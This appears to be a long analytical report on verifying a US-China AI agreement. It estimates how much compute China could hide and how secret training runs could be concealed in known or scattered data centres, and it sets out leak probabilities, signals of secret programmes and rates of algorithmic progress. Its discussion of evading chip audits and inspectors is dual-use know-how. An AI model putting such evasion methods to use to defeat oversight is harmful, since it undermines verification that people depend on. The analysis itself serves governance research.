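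The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, which turns the percentages into these amounts:

| | Share of world total | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the 80% interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Covert project in one branch of the story | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| Top of the 80% interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |

The hidden amounts are larger as a share of China's own stock. If China still has about 10% of the world's AI computing power in 2029, it will own 20 million H100e, and the median hidden amount would be about 7.5% of that.

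"Unambiguous evidence" is a demanding standard. American officials could have a defector's story and photographs of an odd building and still not meet it, so the amount China could hide without arousing any suspicion is presumably smaller. The median also doesn't account for the chance that someone discovers the project once it is running. The authors think that outsiders would very likely discover a project with about 500,000 H100e by 2040 even without better detection technology, though they would be more confident if inspectors had it.

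### What the estimate takes for granted

The low percentages depend on more cooperation than exists now. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author helped write parts of the scenario, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and a few factories make them, so auditors from both countries could check that every new chip went to a licensed data centre.

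The auditors would then look for existing chips. Most are in sites too large to hide, and the auditors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Both countries would move their chips to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect.

Astral Codex Ten says this process could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is slightly above the top of the supplement's interval and twice its median, so it is better read as a cautious limit than as a central estimate. Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that a state could declare, but their figure describes where chips normally are and is little help in estimating how many a state could move elsewhere with a year's warning.

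The customer records look like the weakest part of the plan. Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites was missing 50,000 chips, and American prosecutors say smugglers filled a warehouse with dummy servers to prepare for an inspection. Auditors under an agreement would have more power than Nvidia did, since they could demand to see each chip. But they would depend on Chinese companies for records of chips made in China, and those companies answer to the government that the auditors suspect of cheating. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumption of competent American enforcement.

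Joint control of supply would also reduce a covert project's computing power over time, because the project could not easily replace broken chips. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement believes that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If five years were the average life and failures were random, 1.5 million H100e would shrink to about 550,000 after five years and 200,000 after ten. Operators often retire working chips because newer ones are cheaper to run, so the real decline would probably be slower.

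### What 1.5 million H100e could train

At 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 1.5 million H100e could perform this much training in 100 days:

1,500,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.35 × 8,640,000 ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP

That is nine times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. But if frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year after that, the largest run at the start of 2029 would use about 1.4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, or 30 times as much as the covert one. The covert run would be about as large as the frontier run of late 2026, which would put it roughly two years behind.

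An agreement could shrink the lag by holding back the frontier. The AI Futures Project still expects the covert project to progress slowly, because in its scenario the open projects devote about 100 million H100e to AI research, 200 times the covert project's 500,000. Astral Codex Ten reports that the group calculated a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That result is sensitive to how many of the open projects' methods reach the covert one.

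The median estimate of 1.5 million H100e is for all hidden chips combined, and the largest covert cluster would probably be much smaller. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing, a single site with all of them would need about 1.3 gigawatts. Even if chips were twice as efficient by 2029, the site would need nearly four times the current power of Huawei's campus at Horinger, which satellites can easily see.

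Some commenters doubt that either country would start a secret project. One argues that a government frightened enough of AI to sign such an agreement would also fear its own project. Another replies that each side could still gain an advantage by going somewhat beyond the agreed limit, however low it was. The reply is more persuasive for a government planning its monitoring, which can't assume that its rival's fear will last.

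### Why the percentages do not apply today

Chip companies sold about 20 million H100e from 2022 to the end of 2025. Applying the supplement's interval of 0.1% to 1.4% to that total gives 20,000 to 280,000. Epoch AI's 90% interval for chips smuggled into China over roughly the same period starts at 290,000, so even the low estimate for smuggled chips alone is above the top of that range.

The supplement estimates how many chips could escape a joint audit, but no such audit exists today. China has not agreed to declare its chips or let foreign inspectors see them. Any of the roughly 2.9 million H100e in the country could in principle be used in a secret programme, although large sites are visible from space and most of the chips already have commercial users.

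The two estimates are compatible, however. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 smuggled H100e would be only 0.33% of a world total of 200 million, so China could hide all of those chips in 2029 and stay well inside the supplement's interval. The percentages are low largely because of the expected growth in the world's stock. In absolute terms, the median covert project would have more than twice the computing power that smugglers are thought to have delivered so far.

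Until there is an agreement, a state has to rely on national technical means, spies, and trade records. The IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop and deploy ways to monitor AI computing power without the other side's cooperation, and that the Commerce Department track where American chips are sold. These recommendations suggest that it considers current monitoring inadequate.

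### Verification in layers

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually check large-scale AI work in six largely independent ways. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

Layering checks makes a violation harder to hide. If each of the six checks missed a violation half the time, and the misses were independent, all six would miss it only once in 64 attempts. But a host government that controls access to a building may be able to weaken several checks at once. The misses would then tend to occur together, and all six could miss a violation far more often than once in 64 attempts.

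The layers also do less to reveal a covert cluster. Inspectors cannot attach a monitoring device to a chip they have not found, and built-in features would help only if the chips had them before they disappeared. If only the three layers that rely on people apply, the same calculation gives a one-in-eight chance of missing the cluster.

The layers that depend on hardware are largely untried, and experts would have to try to defeat them before a government could rely on them. Unlike nuclear inspectors, who have decades of experience with their methods, AI inspectors would have almost none.

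An Oxford study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), finds that states could probably verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need purpose-built verification hardware in the data centres and a jointly checked facility that could run tests without revealing either side's secrets. Astral Codex Ten expects the equipment to take one to two years, which may be optimistic, since its author has recommended grants to organisations developing it. Cost seems a minor obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

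How hard an agreement is to verify also depends on where it sets its limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. They propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100e. At 35% utilisation, 1,000 H100s could reach that training limit in about 33 days while drawing only 1.3 megawatts. Satellite surveys would not detect a site that small, so inspectors would have to track the chips themselves.

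A training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is only about 1/500 the size of Grok 4's. A single violation would matter much less today than a secret frontier run, but it would matter more if everyone else had stopped. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the scenario's authors says that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little advantage while the open projects kept growing, but might bring a real one if the rest of the world had dismantled its chip industry.

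### Secret runs in known data centres

A state might be able to conceal a training run without hiding any chips, by taking over part of the stock that outsiders have already counted. The size of the run would depend on the concentration share, which is the fraction of the country's chips used for it.

The concentration share is normally low because competing companies own the chips and use them for many different jobs. A government could raise it by pooling them. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that an American "Manhattan Project" for AI could carry out if the government pooled private chips and spent as large a share of national income as the Apollo programme did. The run could reach about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. The study did not assume that the project would be secret, and spending on that scale would be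 hard to conceal.

The same reasoning can be applied to China's domestic stock of about 2.9 million H100e, again with 35% utilisation and 100 days of training:

| Concentration share | H100e | Training FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29,000 | 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.2 times |
| 10% | 290,000 | 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.8 times |
| 30% | 870,000 | 2.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 5 times |
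| 50% | 1,450,000 | 4.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 9 times |

If frontier runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, one at the end of 2026 would use about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. China would need about 1.6 million H100e, more than half of what it has within its borders. The government would have to take chips from most of the country's large internet companies at once, and their customers would surely notice. Secretly diverting 10% of the chips is much easier to imagine, and would allow a run about as large as a frontier run a year earlier.

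The table assumes that the chips can work together, which limits what any one site can do. Horinger alone could manage about half of Grok 4's training in 100 days. The Chinese developer Z.ai has reportedly built a one-gigawatt data centre. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, a full gigawatt of IT power would run about 476,000 H100e, enough for nearly three times Grok 4's training in 100 days. If the report is right, a single known site in China may soon be able to host a larger run than any Epoch AI had on record when it made its Grok 4 estimate.

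### Why a count of buildings misses a change of purpose

A data centre that switches from serving chatbots to training a model for the state keeps the same chips, cooling fans and substation, so an outsider can't detect the switch by counting them. The data centre's power use may become steadier, which would suggest a switch but not prove it.

The best outside evidence might come from customers who lose computing power. If China's chips are mostly busy, taking 290,000 H100e away for three months would slow popular services or raise the price of rented chips. If many of them are idle, outsiders might not notice. ChinaTalk assumed in its demand count that only 20% of chips were in use at any moment, but the growth in token volumes suggests a higher figure.

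Prices are also a noisy signal. Growing commercial demand and tighter enforcement can explain the steep rise in H200 prices on China's unofficial market without a secret programme. The effect of such a programme would be hard to distinguish from much larger price movements.

### How complete the records would have to be

Inspectors could detect a secret training run from the operators' job records if they could see and trust them, but the records would have to be almost complete. A 100-day run on 100,000 H100s uses 240 million chip-hours, only 0.9% of the roughly 25 billion that China's chips, equivalent to 2.9 million H100s, provide in a year. Inspectors who accounted for 98% of that total could therefore still miss two such runs.

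Checking each cluster separately makes the task much easier. The same run takes up 27% of the year's chip-hours in a cluster of 100,000 H100s, so inspectors could rule it out there even if the records left 20% of the cluster's time unexplained. The national total is the wrong thing to check because most gaps in it would be spread over machines that could never work together on one run.

Some of the rules Kokotajlo suggests would limit the use of known data centres more directly. Rodriguez and Cox mention a requirement that AI companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and no more than 20% for research and development. A 20% allowance would not stop a large run by itself, because 20% of China's whole stock is 580,000 H100e, enough to do three and a half times Grok 4's training in 100 days. They also mention equipment that would restrict an existing data centre to inference.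 This equipment would be a much stronger limit, but engineers still have to build it and show that it works.

### Spreading a run over several sites

Distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model, could combine small clusters into a large run, but the sites must keep exchanging updates to the model. In ordinary training, each group of chips processes its own portion of the data, calculates how the model's internal numbers should change, and combines its changes with those of the other groups before the next step.

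Each training step for a model with a trillion parameters produces an update of 2 terabytes, at two bytes per parameter. A connection that carries 400 gigabits per second takes 40 seconds to send it. If the chips compute for 20 seconds in each step and then wait for the transfer, they are idle two thirds of the time. Connections inside a data centre are far faster, so the delay there is much shorter.

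Researchers have found ways to train models across separate groups of chips with less communication between them. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind trained small language models on eight such groups that communicated 500 times less than usual, and the models performed as well as conventionally trained ones. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a larger model on machines spread over three continents and reported that the machines spent at least 83% of the time computing. That run used about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, roughly 8,000 times less than Grok 4's, so it is weak evidence about frontier-scale training. Google had already trained the first version of Gemini across several data centres in 2023, but over a very fast private network.

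The efficiency lost by spreading a training run across distant sites is too small to rule the approach out. If distance reduced utilisation from 35% to 25%, a 100-day run would take 140 days. Even if utilisation fell by half, the run would take 200 days, which a patient government could accept. A cautious upper estimate should therefore allow for some combination of sites instead of treating the largest one as the limit.

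Whether splitting a training run across many sites would hide it depends on how outsiders look for it. Satellites have more trouble spotting small sites, but there are more sites to find. If each of ten sites had a 10% chance of discovery, and the chances were independent, outsiders would have a 65% chance of finding at least one. To keep the total risk at 10%, each site's chance would have to be about 1%. Small data centres are common and look alike, so the chance of satellites identifying any given site might well be that low.

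A state that splits a training run across ten small sites still needs at least as many chips as it would at one large site, and usually more, to make up for the lost efficiency. An estimate based on chip sales and production covers both cases, but one based on large buildings can miss the small sites.

### Leaks and whistleblowers

People can reveal what satellites and sales records cannot, including the purpose of a known data centre. The chance that someone does so grows with the number of people who know and with the time they have to keep quiet. If each person has the same small chance of exposing the secret each year, and they act independently, the probability of exposure is:

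**P = 1 − e<sup>−rNt</sup>**

N is the number of people, t is the number of years, and r is the yearly chance of a leak per person. In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated r from three exposed secrets, including the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance. His lowest estimate was about four in a million. His sample included only secrets that came out, so the true rate for public leaks may be even lower.

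Espionage should be more likely than voluntary leaks to expose the secret, because foreign intelligence services actively seek it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks espionage would have a better than 70% chance of uncovering a covert project in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. He doesn't give a staff size or duration, but if the project employed 5,000 people for ten years, a 70% chance would correspond to a rate of about 24 in a million per person per year, six times Grimes's figure.

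| People who know | Years | Exposure at 4 in a million | Exposure at 24 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 0.4% | 2% |
| 500 | 10 | 2% | 11% |
| 5,000 | 2 | 4% | 21% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 18% | 70% |

Both rates are little more than guesses for a Chinese AI project. Severe punishment and a controlled press would discourage leaks, but engineers who change companies and talk to colleagues abroad would make them more likely. The assumption that people leak independently of one another is also doubtful, because a scandal or a political purge can make many people willing to talk at once.

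Still, the table suggests that a large project lasting years is much more likely to be exposed by a leak than a small or short one. A covert cluster needs builders, electricians, suppliers and technicians as well as researchers for as long as it operates. A secret run in a known data centre can use the existing staff, many of whom would not know whose model they were hosting. If 200 people knew about a three-month run, the chance of exposure during it would be about 0.1%, even at the higher rate.

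The risk of exposure continues after training if the state uses the model, because more people learn what it can do. In one of ChinaTalk's fictional scenarios, ministries get access to a powerful Chinese model first, then trusted companies, and later the public gets a limited version.

A leak may still leave a foreign government unsure. A rumour that a ministry has an extraordinary model gives little information about how the state trained it or how many chips it used, and a rival might spread the rumour on purpose. A leaked document that names a site or a supplier is more useful, because analysts can check it against satellite images and trade records. An agreement could make such checks routine by protecting whistleblowers and letting inspectors interview staff. The AI Futures Project goes further in its scenario and assumes that reliable lie detectors will exist by 2040, which helps explain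 why it is so confident that neither side would still have a covert project by then.

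## What do researchers, papers and released models give away?

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet nuclear physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, looked for new Western papers on uranium fission and found none. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron, so he knew the field and expected a steady flow of results. He concluded that the work had become secret because foreign governments were trying to build a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, according to a review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books.

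Flyorov was right about the United States, but his letter often gets too much credit. The Linda Hall Library writes that Stalin promptly set up a bomb programme in response. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Soviet intelligence already had better evidence. By October 1941 it held a report from Britain's Maud Committee on the military use of atomic energy (Dyakov, 2013, *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*). Stalin approved new uranium research in September 1942. The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* cites a Soviet science official who remembered Flyorov's letters as one essential reason for that decision, so they probably helped.

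The missing papers also didn't show how far anyone had got. According to the Linda Hall Library, Flyorov found that German publications had stopped too and inferred that Germany was working on a bomb. When he went to Germany in 1945 to investigate, the Soviet team learned that the project had not advanced very far.

### Why the fission papers stopped

Physicists themselves began the effort to keep nuclear research secret. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to persuade his colleagues to withhold their results on chain reactions. Enrico Fermi first responded "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. Fermi later agreed to a delay, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris kept publishing and the plan collapsed. Papers continued to appear freely for about another year, according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*,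 an official American history. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals printed, and open uranium papers disappeared in the middle of that year, according to Dyakov. Journals published the withheld studies in 1946, APS News (2024) reports.

Szilard and his friends wanted secrecy because they feared what Germany might do with the results. They might have achieved it even if the American government had never tried to build a bomb, and Flyorov would then have found the same gap in the journals.

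Flyorov had other innocent explanations to consider. TIME reported during the war that *The Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was open. A reader in Russia could therefore have taken the absence of fission papers as part of a general decline. The lack of any American response to Flyorov's own 1940 discovery also helped convince the Soviets that a bomb project existed, according to a passage quoted by JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog. The blog points out that the Soviet Union had signed a pact with Hitler in August 1939, which was reason enough for Americans not to answer.

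Szilard himself had trouble interpreting other people's secrecy. In January 1939 a secretary at Columbia University opened a telegram by mistake, and Szilard learned that it read "JOLIOT'S EXPERIMENTS SECRET". He assumed that Joliot was studying fission and holding back results until he was ready to publish, as scientists had done for centuries. Joliot was working on fission by then, but he had started only after the telegram's recipient left Paris. Weart says it is not clear what the message was about, so Szilard may have correctly guessed that Joliot was studying fission from a telegram about something else.

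### When silence counts as evidence

Silence is evidence of a secret project only if it is more likely with a project than without one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the size of the effect:

**odds after the silence = odds before × (chance of silence with a project ÷ chance of silence without one)**

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a secret project, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that such a project would lead to silence 90% of the time. The result then depends on how often silence occurs for other reasons:

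| Chance of silence without a project | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a project after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 82% |
| 30% | 3 | 43% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 90% | 1 | 20% |

Before the war, physicists considered secrecy alien to science and very rarely stopped publishing on a whole topic, so Flyorov could reasonably have used a number near 5%. The war made such silences more common, so the right number for 1942 was probably higher.

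The same rule applies if papers keep appearing. If silence would occur 90% of the time with a project and 30% of the time without one, continued publication cuts the probability of a project from 20% to about 3%. But a rival who knows that analysts are watching can allow harmless papers to be published. If that reduces the chance of silence with a project to 30%, the same as without one, the analyst learns nothing from silence or publication. Flyorov did not face this problem, because nobody in America was publishing fission papers to mislead him.

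### What AI developers publish

AI companies keep secrets for ordinary commercial reasons, so silence about AI is much weaker evidence than silence about fission was. A training method that cuts costs by a third is worth a lot of money to a competitor. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, has raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion. Its investors would not want it to publish everything it knows. According to ChinaTalk, some Chinese developers have already stopped releasing their models for download to earn more from them.

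What Chinese developers do publish can still be revealing. In 2026 Meituan, a food-delivery company, announced that it had trained a model called LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. It disclosed the model's size and the amount of training text, and Cunningham used these to estimate the size of the run. A common approximation is six operations for each active parameter and each token. (Parameters are the model's internal numbers, and LongCat uses only about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion at a time.) With 35 trillion tokens, this gives:

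6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

Meituan did not name its chips, but it said they had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out Huawei's Ascend 910C and 950, so Cunningham concludes that Meituan probably used the older 910B or something similar. He estimates the training run took about 33 days. Meituan withheld the actual duration, the utilisation and the failure rate, which would have shown how well the chips worked. Companies prefer to publish flattering numbers, and a large model trained on Chinese chips is good publicity in China.

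Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used to train Kimi K3. Cunningham assumes the same 35 trillion tokens as for LongCat and gets about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If Moonshot used twice as much text, the estimate would double.

Even so, the result suggests that China's public models account for little of its hardware, and they give no information about the rest. At 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, about 8,000 H100e could perform 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days. Those 8,000 are less than 0.3% of the roughly 2.9 million H100e in the country. Cunningham thinks the final run may use a fifth or less of the computing that goes into developing a model, which would raise the share to about 1.4% or somewhat more.

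Investors can learn things that the public does not. In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent about four hours answering questions from potential investors, and a transcript soon spread online. In it he reportedly said that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells, or roughly 10,000 H100e. Huawei had earlier announced its support for DeepSeek's V4 model without saying which stage of training used its chips, and the transcript does not settle this either. Cunningham concludes that the chips could serve DeepSeek's users and do much of the later, less demanding training, but that nobody has shown they did the main training run.

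A sudden change in how much a laboratory publishes is better evidence of concealment than a consistently low level. If a laboratory normally publishes 12 papers a year at random intervals, the chance of none in six months is e<sup>−6</sup>, or about 1 in 400, so an analyst could reject chance as the cause of such a gap. The laboratory might still have changed its policy before selling shares, or lost the team that wrote the papers. To separate these explanations, the analyst would have to check whether comparable laboratories had also stopped publishing and whether the gap affected one topic or all of them.

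### Researchers who move, travel or disappear

A secret programme needs good researchers, and China has a limited number of leading ones. ChinaTalk points out that they form a close circle and that many have worked abroad. If 20 of them stopped publishing and attending conferences in the same year, former colleagues would notice. Beijing may be wary of giving secret work to people with so many foreign contacts but, according to ChinaTalk, has no real alternative.

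The signal is much weaker if the state recruits a team inside a company that keeps operating normally. Suppose a laboratory publishes 40 papers a year and moves a tenth of its researchers to secret work. Its output would fall to about 36, but the count would typically vary by about six either way by chance alone. In ChinaTalk's fictional account of a secret Chinese model, the developer Z.ai keeps releasing consumer models and research while a separate part of the company works for the government.

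In the same story, the researchers on the government side must surrender their passports. A real rule like that would look suspicious, but a government without a secret model could also have good reasons for it. Foreign companies might hire the researchers away, and foreign spies might recruit them. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer writing in the agency's journal, urges case officers to pursue AI sources and lists the performance of frontier models among the subjects worth collecting intelligence on. He thinks many people in AI have mixed feelings about their work, which could make them willing to talk. A Chinese security official who read the article might well restrict travel for every leading AI researcher, whatever they were working on. If 60% of governments without a secret model would impose such limits, and 90% of those with one, then seeing the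 limits should raise a 20% suspicion of a secret model to only 27%.

American laboratories currently show few of these signs. In his congressional testimony, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith contrasts them with the Manhattan Project, which hid its atomic bomb scientists in the New Mexico desert. Today's AI researchers travel, publish and change jobs. Feith wants stricter controls on insiders because of the risk of theft. If American companies adopted them, an analyst in Beijing would have the same difficulty telling a security measure from a secret programme.

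Most of the signals that an outsider might look for have several plausible causes:

| Signal | How a secret programme could cause it | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer technical papers | Officials forbid publication | Commercial secrecy, a coming share sale, research that failed |
| Undisclosed chips or training data | The same chips train a secret model | Smuggled chips, copied data, fear of helping competitors |
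| A leading researcher stops publishing | The state has recruited them | Promotion to management, a new company, an employer that bans papers |
| Limits on travel | Staff know about a secret model | Fear of poaching, foreign spies or arrest abroad |
| A late or cancelled release | Ministries keep the model | Disappointing results, safety tests, too few chips to serve users |

Several weak signals can add up to strong evidence, but only if they have separate causes. If three independent signals are each twice as likely when a secret programme exists, all three together are eight times as likely, which would raise a 20% suspicion to 67%. But a single new security law could lead to fewer papers, travel limits and delayed releases all at once. Together they would then be little better evidence than one signal, and the suspicion should be closer to 33%.

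A well-placed human source could reveal more than any of these signals, but Mulligan warns that language models make it easier for such sources to invent reports. A paid informant could use one to keep supplying plausible details about a model that doesn't exist. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a secret model exists, that an honest informant with access would report it 80% of the time if it did, and that invention or error would produce the same report 20% of the time if it didn't. The report should then raise the probability to about 17%. Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police, similarly feared in 1942 that genuine intelligence from Britain was disinformation.

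### What the gap between public models measures

The two estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag, about eight months on CAISI's tests and about two on the tests DeepSeek chose, both compare models that anyone can use. The gap between the best models each country has is:

**true gap = public gap + American internal lead − Chinese internal lead**

An internal lead is the number of months by which a country's best unreleased model is ahead of its best public one. If the public gap is eight months, small changes in the internal leads can matter a great deal:

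| American internal lead | Chinese internal lead | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 13 months |
| 1 month | 6 months | 3 months |
| 1 month | 12 months | China leads by 3 months |

Better tests of public models would make the eight-month estimate of the public gap more reliable, but they wouldn't improve the estimates of either internal lead. The public gap can't rule out the last row, and a comparison with the hardware doesn't clearly rule it out either. If a year's lead took five times Kimi K3's estimated training compute, in line with the growth of frontier runs, the final run would need about 40,000 H100e for 100 days, or 1.4% of China's domestic stock. Developers would also need many more chips for experiments. A 12-month Chinese lead over the country's own public models still looks unlikely, because developers would have to find a year's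 worth of better methods without help from public American models, not because China lacks chips.

### How far internal models run ahead of release

American companies provide some evidence of how long a laboratory normally has a model before the public does. METR, an American organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. It added the result to the public chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on 8 May, five to ten weeks later. Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems.

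OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra internally for at least 27 days before the first customers got access. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, Reuters reported. It began giving selected organisations access on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, so a foreign government that tested it would still underestimate what OpenAI has. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), OpenAI let the UK AI Security Institute test a pre-release version with the relevant safeguards switched off. This allowed the institute to measure the model's hacking ability more accurately, but Beijing can't expect the same access.

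On 6 October OpenAI also published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, many with proofs that a computer can check, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). The same model was behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Outside mathematicians could judge these results, but they could not try the model on their own problems or find out whether it was equally good at anything else.

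These delays are minimums, because outsiders don't know when the models first became capable. They suggest that American companies' internal models are at least one or two months ahead of their released ones. They are a poor guide to how long a state might hide a model, because a company earns money by releasing a model and loses customers if a competitor releases one first. A ministry that wanted a model for spying or cyberattacks would have neither reason to hurry and might never release it.

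### Would Beijing keep its best model secret?

In June 2026 Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted that China would have a model as capable as Mythos before the end of the year. ChinaTalk's staff then debated what Beijing would do with it. Four of them put the probability that the state would keep the full model for itself at 10%, 15%, 20% and 45%.

The three who thought it unlikely doubted that the state would want to take over. Private companies have built China's best models, and one thinks Xi Jinping's earlier crackdown on technology firms taught him that the state is bad at producing breakthroughs. Another pointed out that Moonshot had released Kimi K3 without visible interference. The people who could explain the risks to officials also tend to work for companies that want to sell models.

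The fourth, Irene Zhang, based her 45% partly on history. China kept its nuclear and missile programmes highly secret in their early years, and from the 1960s it built whole industrial cities in remote regions to protect them from attack and observation. She argues that a model is in many ways easier to hide than a factory, because so many companies are already training models and nobody outside knows what most of the chips are doing. The comparison is persuasive for a model inside an existing company, but the old programmes, unlike AI development, did not depend on researchers with personal contacts in California.

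The secret scenario also shows why a steady flow of releases should not be too reassuring. In the story, Z.ai gives the public a weakened version of its model and ministries and the armed forces the full one. Foreigners have no proof that the model is exceptional, but they begin to suspect it when Chinese hackers break into the systems of smaller countries, whose defences are weaker than those of the United States. A state that used its hidden model would probably leave similar evidence, but foreign investigators would still have to show that the attackers had used a new model and not just more people.

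Bayes' rule also applies to Tang's prediction. Suppose an analyst put the chance of a Chinese company building a Mythos-level model by a certain date at 60%, and the chance that Beijing would then keep it secret at 22.5%, the average of the four ChinaTalk estimates. The chance of a secret model would be 13.5%. If the date passed and no such model had appeared in public, that chance would rise to only 25%, because the most likely explanation would still be that nobody had built one.

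That explanation becomes less plausible the longer the silence lasts. Suppose that after another year the analyst judged from China's chips and past progress that a company had a 90% chance of having built the model. If there were still no sign of it, the probability that Beijing was hiding one would be 67%. That figure would range from 47% with the lowest of ChinaTalk's four estimates of Beijing's intentions to 80% with the highest.

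## How much could secret algorithmic advances add?

An analyst who correctly counted every chip a rival owned could still underestimate a hidden model's capability, because better methods raise effective compute without adding hardware. Published estimates of how fast methods improve range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year. Much of the disagreement arises because they measure different things. The highest estimates measure how quickly followers reproduce a known result, which is a poor guide to how far a secret programme could get ahead.

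### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they compare the training compute of equally capable models from different years.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how quickly algorithms improved, using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's errors from its size and the amount of text it learned from. It then lets the same size and text count for more each year, and finds the growth rate that best fits the data. The compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement each year, which most people round to 3. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large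 amounts of text. It leaves out post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured broader abilities. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single capability scale, then fitted this formula:

**capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b**

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Three generations of Meta's Llama models give an average k of 0.168. They were used because the models within each generation share the same methods and differ mainly in size. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6. The estimate ranges from 1 to 50, mostly because the three generations give different values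 of k. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly later developers reach a capability that someone has already demonstrated. Using models from 2023 to 2025, its author tracked the smallest training run that had reached each of several scores on a general index. The size of that run fell by a median factor of 16 a year across the scores, and by a mean factor of about 60 using weights the author chose.

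| Source | Yearly rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | Compute needed to predict text equally well, pre-training only |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 (1 to 50) | Compute needed for equal benchmark results, without distilled models |
| MIRI, median | 16 | Compute needed to repeat a known result, by any method |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60 | The same, with the author's weights |

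The figure of 60 depends heavily on one extreme result. The full post, also titled *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, gives a rate of about 30,000 for an index score of 45 and about 2 for a score of 50. The median, 16, is the better summary because outliers affect it much less. A critic in the comments called the method unreliable and pointed out that developers increasingly tune their models for benchmarks, but his own forecast implied a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year for one high score. The post's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

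Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and puts the efficiency gain for all training at about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Its author, who contributed to some of the estimates, says the evidence is poor. He points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a 10-fold annual gain would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, although the two designs are not very different.

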